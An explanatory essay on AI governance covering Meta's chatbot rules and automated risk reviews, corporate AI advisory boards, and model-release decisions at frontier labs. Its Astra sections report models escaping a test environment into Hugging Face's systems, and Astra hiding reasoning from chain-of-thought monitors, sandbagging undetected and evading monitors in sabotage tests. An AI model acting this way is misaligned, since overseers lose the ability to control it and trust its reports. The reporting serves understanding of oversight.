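Approval by an ethics specialist does not guarantee that a policy is acceptable. In August 2025, Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* covered a Reuters investigation of Meta's internal standards for its chatbots. The document, more than 200 pages long, allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, produce false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff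 and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the examples involving children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the company had not changed other passages that Reuters had raised. Meta later changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers and conversations about self-harm, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*.

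The document does not show how the approval worked. The chief ethicist may have read every page and accepted it, objected and been overruled, or signed a long document after reading only part of it and relying on colleagues for the rest, as the chair of Coast IRB did with the protocol for a fictitious gel. The decision also may not have come from a standing review board. But these details matter little in judging the review. Either the passages were mistakes that several departments failed to notice, or they were deliberate and the same departments agreed to something the company later said it should never have allowed.

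Journalists' questions achieved what internal approval had not. This suggests that a company should be able to say, before outsiders ask, who reviewed the riskiest passages of a policy and what they thought of those passages, not just which departments signed off.

### Automating product reviews at Meta

Meta has also reduced the number of products that human reviewers see. Previously, the company's risk assessors had to approve a new feature before it could reach billions of users, checking whether it might violate privacy, harm children or spread misinformation. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

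Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met those requirements. Human reviewers no longer examine projects by default. The product team decides whether to request a human review, which it may do if a project involves new risks or if it wants more advice.

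Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would still make decisions about products and user data in the European Union, where the law on online platforms is stricter.

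There is a good case for automating part of this work. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, said that it could reduce duplicated effort, as long as people kept checking the system. Reviewers who no longer have to approve minor changes, such as a new button colour, have more time for risky ones, such as a feature that shows teenagers' locations to strangers. Microsoft also uses a short questionnaire to sort generative AI projects by risk and assign requirements to them automatically. But its staff must report any project that meets the written criteria for a sensitive use, whether or not they want advice.

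The weakness of Meta's process is that it relies on product teams to recognise the risks of their own work. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers were not privacy experts, and that the company judged them on how quickly they launched products and not primarily on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

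In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, reportedly more than 100 (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports the company's explanation that technology could now handle routine processes. With fewer reviewers, Meta would find it harder to return to human review if the automated system performed badly.

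The reviewers lost influence because most projects stopped reaching them, so management did not need to override any of their decisions. This happened even though, according to current and former employees, an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission had required privacy reviews since 2012. Requiring reviews may have little effect if the company can choose who or what carries them out.

Nobody outside Meta can tell whether its products have become riskier as a result, because the company has not published what its human reviewers used to change. Its audits could help answer this, but they would have to be large. If Meta automated 900 of every 1,000 reviews, and 2% of the products in those automated reviews had a serious problem that a person would have caught, 18 flawed products would reach users. A random audit of 50 automated decisions would have more than a one-in-three chance of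 missing all 18.

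## AI advisory boards whose advice can be rejected

Companies have sometimes backed away from products that their outside advisers opposed, but the advice alone has not always been enough. OpenAI planned to offer erotic conversations in ChatGPT even though its advisers unanimously objected. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, announced a plan for armed drones in schools a few weeks after its ethics board voted against a much more limited version. Both companies later put these plans on hold. Axon did so on the day most of its ethics board resigned, and OpenAI did so while under pressure from several sources.

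### OpenAI's council and adult mode

In September 2025 OpenAI said it was convening a council of experts in mental health, youth development and the way people use computers. According to *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the council would advise on product, research and policy decisions, while the company would remain accountable for its choices. OpenAI introduced the members on 14 October in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The council is separate from the safety committee of OpenAI's board.

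A few hours later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. Altman had not warned staff, and the timing frustrated some of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. When critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

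In January OpenAI briefed the council on the plan, and all eight members opposed it, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. They argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member pointed to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

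In early March OpenAI delayed the launch again, this time without setting a new date. A spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personal, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. The Journal's report on the council came out after this delay. At that point OpenAI still planned to release the product, which would write erotic text but not produce explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

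On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The company said it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. By early September it had neither released nor formally cancelled the feature, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### What the council can take credit for

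OpenAI had plenty of reasons to stop. The table combines details from the two newspapers' reporting, as relayed by The Decoder, The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), Business Today (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*:

| Pressure | Details |
|---|---|
| The council | All members opposed the plan in January |
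| Staff | Some feared compulsive use and the loss of real relationships, and a senior employee left partly over the issue |
| Investors | Some saw a small potential gain for a large risk to OpenAI's reputation |
| Age checks | At one point the system took minors for adults about 12% of the time |
| Training | Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which engineers found hard to filter out |
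| Lawsuits | At least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths |
| Priorities | OpenAI was dropping "side quests", and closed its video app Sora in the same week |

The council's January vote can't explain why OpenAI missed its first launch date, which was in December. It might have contributed to the March delay, but OpenAI still said then that adult mode was coming, so the vote had not persuaded it to give up the idea.

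OpenAI said it shelved the feature to study emotional attachment. This is the best evidence for the council's influence, because emotional dependence was one of the council's two main objections. However, employees had raised much the same concern, and a company might prefer to announce that it needs more research than to admit that its investors see little profit in a product.

Accounts of the Financial Times report differ on how much the advisers mattered. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP story, mentions pushback from staff and investors but not from the advisers. The Next Web includes the advisers but suggests, as its own inference, that the investors' objection may have been decisive. The Financial Times's sources said only that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

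The age-check problem would have existed even if the council had never met. About 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so an error rate of 12% could have let about 12 million of them into erotic chats. The Financial Times gave an error rate of more than 10%, but that figure may include adults whom the system took for minors, in which case it doesn't show how many minors would have got through. OpenAI said its system performed in line with industry standards and that no such system could be completely foolproof.

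With this many pressures, asking what would have happened without the council may give a misleading answer. Suppose the age-check errors and the investors' doubts would each have stopped the launch alone. Removing either one would change nothing, so neither would seem to have had any effect, even though together they explain the result. It is more useful to ask how much the council raised the chance that OpenAI would stop. If the council raised that chance from 90% to 95%, its advice would change the outcome in one such case out of 20.

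Nobody outside OpenAI can quantify the council's influence. Its objection was not enough to stop the project in January, and the state of the age checks would probably have caused a delay without it. The objection may have contributed to the shelving by strengthening the position of employees who already wanted to stop. Internal messages from January to March would show whether those employees, or the executives who made the decision, mentioned the council.

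OpenAI credits its advisers with more influence over parental controls. It says it consulted individual council members on which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager may be in distress, and that their feedback shaped the tone of the messages. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because the advice helped OpenAI build something it had already decided to build, while following the advice against adult mode would require it to give something up.

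### Axon's promise on face recognition

Axon created an AI ethics board in 2018 to advise on policing products, but gave it no power to approve them. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) lists 11 outside members with backgrounds in fields such as computer science, policing and civil liberties. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended.

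The board concluded in June 2019 that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It said police should not use the technology there until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. It also asked Axon to commit not to develop face-matching products for the cameras or its online evidence service.

Axon accepted a narrower version of this advice. Smith said the company would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", according to Complex. This wording left Axon free to continue its research and to reverse the decision later. The headline of Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019) made the promise sound broader than it was, saying that Axon had agreed to keep face recognition off its products.

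Still, the board probably affected Axon's decision. Smith said at the time that without it, the company might have gone ahead before understanding what could go wrong. Executives rarely say so plainly what they would have done otherwise, though the remark also reflected well on Axon for setting up the board.

Axon might have held back from using face recognition for a while even without the board's advice. Motorola Solutions, its closest competitor in body cameras, says it has also held back from using face recognition to identify people proactively, although it could add the technology. Public opposition also pushed several large technology companies to pause sales of face recognition to police, according to an Associated Press report carried by Sentinel Colorado.

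### Resignations over armed drones

In spring 2022 Axon asked its AI ethics board about a small pilot of Taser-equipped drones. Police would use a drone only where it might avoid the need to fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot. Knowing that Axon might proceed anyway, the board also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need and began writing a public report.

On 2 June, soon after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far more ambitious plan to place armed drones in schools and other public places in advance, alongside cameras streaming live video. Before the announcement, board members had pleaded with the company to pull back, according to Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They said that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them and that the plan went against years of warnings about constant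 surveillance.

Nine of the board's 12 members resigned on 6 June, and Axon paused the project the same day. Balsamo (2022), in *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, reports that Smith had told the Associated Press the week before that he was going ahead with the project. The board's vote, private pleas and public rebuke had failed to stop him. This is much stronger evidence of influence than anything in OpenAI's case, because Smith reversed his position within days and the resignations were the obvious new event.

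Even so, other critics may have contributed to the decision, and Axon lost little by pausing. Barry Friedman, a law professor who was one of the nine, thought that even on its own best timeline the company could not have produced anything for a couple of years. Smith also did not promise to drop the project. He presented the announcement as an attempt to start a conversation, and said Axon would keep consulting people about "the best path forward".

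The members who resigned also seem to have objected to more than the drones. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine who left had supported it. A member could reasonably support a limited test for police and still resign when the company bypassed the board to announce something much riskier.

The resigning members said they had earlier influenced Axon's decisions to keep face recognition out of its products, withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, and support laws to control licence plate readers. Their account is more credible because people resigning in protest have little reason to flatter the company, though they may have wanted to believe that their years on the board had achieved something.

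### Whether accepted advice lasts

In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes the trial as limited. About 50 officers wore the cameras during daylight, and the software looked for 7,065 people on two watch lists. Colleagues at the station examined any matches later. The officers on patrol did not learn of them, so a false match could not lead an officer to stop the wrong person in the street.

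Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said it was not a product launch. He also said Axon had continued laboratory research on face recognition since 2019. The trial and the laboratory research are compatible with his promise not to commercialise the technology "at this time", but hard to reconcile with the board's request that Axon stop developing face-matching products.

It isn't clear that the technology met the board's conditions either. Smith said it had become "significantly more accurate". But Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, which suggests it may not yet work equally well for everyone. Friedman wanted the company to publish its evaluations so others could check.

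The board had planned to return to face recognition once the technology met its conditions. By the time of the trial, most of the people who had set those conditions had left. Resigning probably helped them stop the drones, but it also meant they had no say in what Axon did next with face recognition, and the company was left to judge for itself whether it had met the board's conditions.

Edmonton's police commission also reviewed the trial in September 2025 and raised no objections, according to Biometric Update. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day the police announced the trial, and warned that the trial did not have approval. The police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need approval. A review that starts on the day of the announcement has little chance of changing the plan unless the reviewer can make the police wait.

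The 2019 recommendation therefore seems to have limited what Axon sold for about six years, but it seems to have been less effective at limiting what Axon developed. Many people may have avoided false matches in that time. Advice with measurable conditions might have lasted longer. If the board had specified a maximum error rate for each group and named an outside laboratory to measure it, Axon would have found it harder to decide alone that the technology was ready.

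### Google's council and a police committee

Google formed an eight-member outside council in late March 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, before it had time to influence a product. One member withdrew within days, and more than 2,400 employees signed a petition to remove another, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her comments about transgender people and immigrants. KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* quotes one researcher who saw the council as "ethics-washing", meaning a show of ethics to avoid regulation. Joanna Bryson, who had agreed to serve on the council, doubted that Google wanted members merely for display.

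The episode is better evidence of employees' power than of advisers' weakness. Google's staff had already pushed it to drop a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video before they pushed it to drop the council. When a company chooses advisers its staff won't accept, it loses the support of the people most likely to act on the advice.

West Midlands Police in England has a data ethics committee that publishes its minutes, so researchers can measure how often the force follows advice it doesn't have to take. This information is mostly hidden for OpenAI's council and Axon's board. A researcher could list each piece of advice in the minutes, then check whether the police adopted it, adopted part of it or went ahead unchanged. They would need to count advice to stop a project separately from advice to clarify a document, because a force could follow 90% of its committee's suggestions while rejecting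 all the important ones. Even a high adoption rate for important advice could include changes the police had already planned.

### How advisers can have influence without power

Publicity can hurt a company that ignores its advisers, but only if they are free to speak. Axon's board members signed confidentiality agreements that let them discuss a technology once it was public, but not products still in development or products that Axon never brought to market. These terms protect trade secrets, but they also hide cases where advisers persuade a company to abandon a dangerous idea early. The public record may therefore understate how much advisers achieve.

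How much bad publicity hurts a company also depends on who buys its product. Axon sells mainly to police forces, which may not mind if civil liberties groups dislike a camera. The board repeatedly told Axon that its real customer was the community the police serve, and Friedman later described trying to change the company's thinking on this as "a painful struggle". ChatGPT's users include parents who can stop paying for it. OpenAI was also preparing for a possible stock market listing in 2026, which gave it another reason to care about its reputation.

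Advisers can publicize their objections by resigning, but only once. Resigning is more convincing than issuing a critical statement because they give something up, although Axon's members had other careers and lost at most $15,000 a year. A company can easily dismiss one resignation as a personal disagreement, but it has to explain the loss of nine of its 12 advisers, as happened at Axon.

Mass resignation also leaves the company with friendlier advisers. If all eight opponents of Axon's drone pilot were among the nine who left, then the three who stayed had all supported it. Threatening to resign may therefore influence a company more than resigning does. Axon's board members had stayed when the company rejected their advice before, so Smith may not have expected them to leave over the drones.

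Employees who share an advisory board's concerns can keep working on them when the board is not meeting. Axon trained its employees on implicit bias at its board's suggestion. The board did not have time to examine every product, so it also asked for checklists that engineers could use without consulting it. At OpenAI, employees shared the council's concerns and saw far more of the work than the council did. An employee who doubts a product can point to eight outside experts who agree, which is safer than objecting alone. But the board loses this influence when sympathetic employees leave, as one of OpenAI's senior employees did.

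Legal exposure may be the most underrated source of an advisory board's influence. If a teenager came to harm after using adult mode, the family's lawyers could cite the advisers' unanimous warning as evidence that OpenAI had foreseen the danger. OpenAI already listed the lawsuits over users' deaths among the main risks to its business, so its executives had reason to take this legal risk seriously. No report shows that the council's warning led them to do so. The same risk could also lead a company to stop asking for written advice, or to ask only questions whose answers wouldn't hurt it in court.

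### Whether advisers are more candid when they don't decide

Defenders of advisory boards argue that people speak more freely when they don't have to make the decision. An adviser can call a product dangerous without having to decide what happens to the staff who built it. Managers may also be more willing to share early ideas with people who cannot veto them. Axon's board reported that the company had answered its detailed questions and that confidentiality had encouraged open conversation.

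Advisory boards can be candid, but so can bodies with more power. Members of OpenAI's council used the phrase "sexy suicide coach" in their advice to the company. Google Cloud's committee voted unanimously to refuse a credit-scoring deal, and research ethics committees regularly tell professors in writing what is wrong with their studies. There is no good evidence that giving those committees less power would make them franker. Advisers who want to keep their seats may also soften their criticism, whether or not they can stop a project.

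The more convincing part of the argument is that a product team that fears a veto might hide its plans until it is too late to change them easily. But boards without a veto were not always told early either. Altman announced adult mode three months before the January briefing at which the council opposed it, and Axon showed its board a limited pilot but then announced a plan for schools. A company that wants candid advice early can require its teams to ask for it, even if the advisers have the power to delay a launch.

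A patient's right to refuse treatment is a good reason to keep hospital ethics committees advisory, but a company has no comparable right to release a chatbot.

Board members may say less if they expect their words to be published, and managers may stop sharing plans with them. A reasonable compromise is to keep the discussion private and publish the conclusion with the company's reply. Axon's board did part of this in 2019, when it asked the company to respond publicly to its report on face recognition. The board had started a similar report on the drone pilot in 2022, but Smith announced the school drones before it could finish. If Axon had needed to wait for that report, the public would have known about the 8–4 vote before hearing that armed drones could protect schools.

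## Who decides on model releases at frontier AI developers

OpenAI's chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision to release a new model. The staff group that reviews the model's dangers can only make recommendations. OpenAI's directors can reverse the decision, but the chair of their safety committee has declined to say whether the committee has ever delayed a release. At Google DeepMind, it isn't clear that anyone outside top management can stop a release.

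Even so, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, sometimes hold back models, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. It is harder to tell whether a review body, an executive, a written rule or the government caused these decisions, because the companies mostly used "we" when announcing them.

### How OpenAI approves a model

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could create an unprecedented danger and needs safeguards during development.

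Staff test each new frontier model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees. If the group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, it also assesses a second report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger protection. After that, the decision moves up the company:

| Body | Members | Power over a release |
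|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Appointed by OpenAI's leadership for one-year terms | Recommends |
| OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive or a person he designates | Decides, and can accept any remaining risk |
| Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Can review decisions and require information |
| Board | Directors | Can reverse a decision or order a different course |

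Leadership can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". The group therefore can't hold up a model by withholding approval, as a research ethics committee can with a study. Its members also depend on leadership, whose decisions they review, for reappointment.

One argument for this arrangement is that somebody has to answer for the decision, and a chief executive is easier to hold responsible than a committee whose members the public can't name. OpenAI also documents the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits on very sensitive information. An executive who overrode the group would therefore risk colleagues finding out, but those colleagues would have to ask, and the framework does not require OpenAI to tell the public about an override.

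The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing leadership's ability to override the group. The institute is a nonprofit that grades AI companies twice a year, using a panel of seven outside experts. It is not neutral, since its chief executive has called on governments to stop the creation of superhuman, autonomous AI systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The recommendation would give the group binding power but would do little for its independence unless someone other than leadership also appointed the members.

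OpenAI may also relax its own safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

### The directors' safety committee

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, says the committee can halt releases. Kolter described a weaker power, saying that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Under the framework, the power to reverse a decision belongs to the board, so an executive can refuse the committee's request until the board acts. This may matter little in practice,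 because the committee's members are directors and an executive would find their request hard to ignore.

The committee is more independent of management than the Safety Advisory Group. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024. Kolter sits on the board of the Foundation, which controls the company. He is not on the company's own board, but he can attend its meetings and see what it learns about safety decisions. In October 2025 OpenAI promised, in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing its new corporate structure, that safety would come before financial considerations in decisions about safety and security. The agreement with California names Kolter, so OpenAI would find it difficult to sideline him quietly.

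Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped a release or required changes to one, citing confidentiality. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that has clashed with OpenAI, said the commitments could be "a really big deal" or just words on paper, and that nobody yet knew which.

In September 2026, OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, would join the committee. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A company that wanted the committee only to approve its decisions would be unlikely to choose him. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable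 behavior and results", but so far outsiders can verify very little of the committee's work.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, bars the release of a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. OpenAI must write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. For European purposes, the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks. The company still decides what is acceptable, and it presents major changes to the framework to the directors "for oversight", not explicitly for approval.

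All these bodies depend on the employees who do the testing. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains. If the newspaper is right, the test reports these bodies receive could get worse even if the formal decision process stayed the same.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

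Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but did not need the Trust's consent. Anthropic designed the Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose most of the company's directors. The Trust's influence over a release was therefore indirect, through its role in choosing the directors who oversaw the chief executive.

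In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the company's reasoning that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. This could well be true, but any developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most developers probably see themselves that way. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

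The table combines the expert panel's grades with the companies' answers to the institute's survey:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade for governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ |
| Grade for safety framework | B− | C+ | C | C− |
| How far the company says it has implemented its framework | Substantially | In progress | Fully | Substantially |

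Google DeepMind was the only one of the four companies to report fully implementing its framework, but the institute could not tell which of the company's internal bodies could halt a release independently of executives. A company can fully implement a framework that gives nobody that power. The institute recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and commission independent audits. It praised Meta for describing threats in more detail than before, but said that Meta needed a way to audit its framework and better protection for employees who report problems.

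The survey also found gaps between what companies test and what they release. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety evaluations and had not mentioned them in the summary it published with the model. OpenAI said that outside testers had finished testing its model only after it was in broad use inside the company. A review that controls only public release comes too late to prevent any harm a model causes during internal use.

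### Claude Mythos and two government interventions

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company gave access to selected organisations instead of releasing the model to the public. This was a material change from an ordinary release because it limited who could use the model to attack other people's computers.

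Anthropic made this decision two months after withdrawing its commitment to pause, so a company can evidently hold back a model without having promised to do so. The government doesn't appear to have forced the decision either. According to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*, concern about Mythos probably helped bring about a presidential order in June that asked companies to let officials examine new models before release, so the government was reacting to Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic's own judgement is therefore the most likely explanation, but the public accounts do not identify who exercised it, so the decision cannot be clearly credited to either the Responsible Scaling Officer or the Trust.

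The government's role was much clearer in June. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, and a company executive called the release "deliberately more conservative". Within days the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before foreigners, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline.

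The same month, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 in stages. Lutnick called Altman and advised against even a limited launch until other agencies had agreed. OpenAI then began with a small group of testers and let the government approve each customer's access, though it said publicly that this should not become the normal process.

In these two cases, it is unusually clear what the companies would otherwise have done, because Fable 5 was already available and OpenAI had shown officials its plan for GPT-5.6 before Lutnick called. There is no public record of an internal review body changing a frontier model's release so quickly.

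Being independent of a company's profits doesn't make the government a better judge of risk, since an outside authority can still have interests of its own. Some experts questioned the legal basis for the letter to Anthropic, and cybersecurity specialists thought the concerns about Fable 5 were overblown. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, which gave critics reason to suspect that safety wasn't the real motive.

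### OpenAI's pause on Astra

OpenAI's next major model was called Astra. The company held back some of the work on it for several weeks in the summer of 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Other OpenAI models escape a test environment and break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
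| 18 August | OpenAI reveals a two-week pause in part of its training, and says its largest planned run of that kind is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

The written threshold seems to explain the first announcement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Preparedness Framework, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company had committed in the framework to pausing development at this threshold. OpenAI applied the rule cautiously, pausing when it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold.

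But the threshold can't fully explain the two-week pause. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that Astra might be Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 18 August, describes the pause in the past tense. If the pause was over by then, it must have started by 4 August, before OpenAI reached that conclusion. Early test results may already have worried the company, but the July incident is the more obvious cause.

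OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This is hard to reconcile with its later *Path to Astra* (2026), which says the company paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to secure its systems. The incident probably prompted the broad pause, and the threshold then added stricter requirements for Astra.

The government seems to have had less influence here than in June. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the government had asked for no changes to Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The federal review was voluntary and did not amount to permission to release. Still, Lutnick's telephone call had come only weeks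 earlier, and executives may have wanted to show caution before officials demanded it. A list of government requests would not include that kind of influence.

In its four main announcements about Astra, the company did not say what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether the directors' committee reviewed the decision, or who made the final decision. The group may have been decisive, or it may have agreed to something that executives already wanted after an embarrassing security failure. Publishing the group's recommendation, with the technical details removed, would help outsiders tell which happened.

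The pause led OpenAI to secure its training systems, keep some work on hold for weeks, and at first limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. But OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first announcement, under the same framework that had slowed it. Critics such as Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's chief executive, argue that a temporary pause by one company is not enough. For judging internal review, the length of the pause matters less than whether OpenAI would have kept waiting if the safeguards had failed their tests. Astra's case doesn't show this, because OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough.

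### Releasing a model with a known weakness

OpenAI released Astra although its own tests had found that one safeguard was getting weaker. The company monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controlled this reasoning better than its predecessor and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.

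OpenAI responded that these results came largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. The company said it took the trend seriously and was still investigating.

This is a reasonable defence, but some of the reassuring evidence depends on the weakened safeguard. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. If the monitors relied on its written reasoning, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because it revealed less, rather than because it behaved better. OpenAI's tests with planted temptations are more convincing because they recorded what the model tried to do. Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems, whereas its predecessor, without its usual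 safeguards, tried in 56% of tests.

No public evidence shows that a reviewer objected to the release, so this is not a known case of a company overriding its reviewers. The company disclosed the weakness itself, but the overview doesn't show whether the Safety Advisory Group considered the finding minor or accepted it reluctantly.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August, while OpenAI was explaining its pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

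Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. In February, Anthropic had also withdrawn its old commitment to pause. The decision therefore looks more like executive judgement than a fixed rule being applied, though the chief executive may only have announced what others had urged. Political pressure may also have contributed, since Anthropic had signed voluntary safety commitments with the White House in September.

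Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the six-week delay to one training run. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Even if that is right, the delay could be worthwhile if Anthropic used it to fix a serious security problem.

### When regulation delays a release

Regulation has delayed frontier models fairly often, but mostly for reasons other than catastrophic risk. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the European Union and 7% in the United Kingdom, relative to the United States.

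GovAI's researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine mainly to other causes, such as unsupported languages or a shortage of computing power. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its limits on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but its rules for general-purpose models were not yet enforceable during the study period.

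Of the four companies, Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases in the EU (about 26%) and had the lowest governance grade in the AI Safety Index. A company can therefore delay many releases because of outside rules without having strong internal review.

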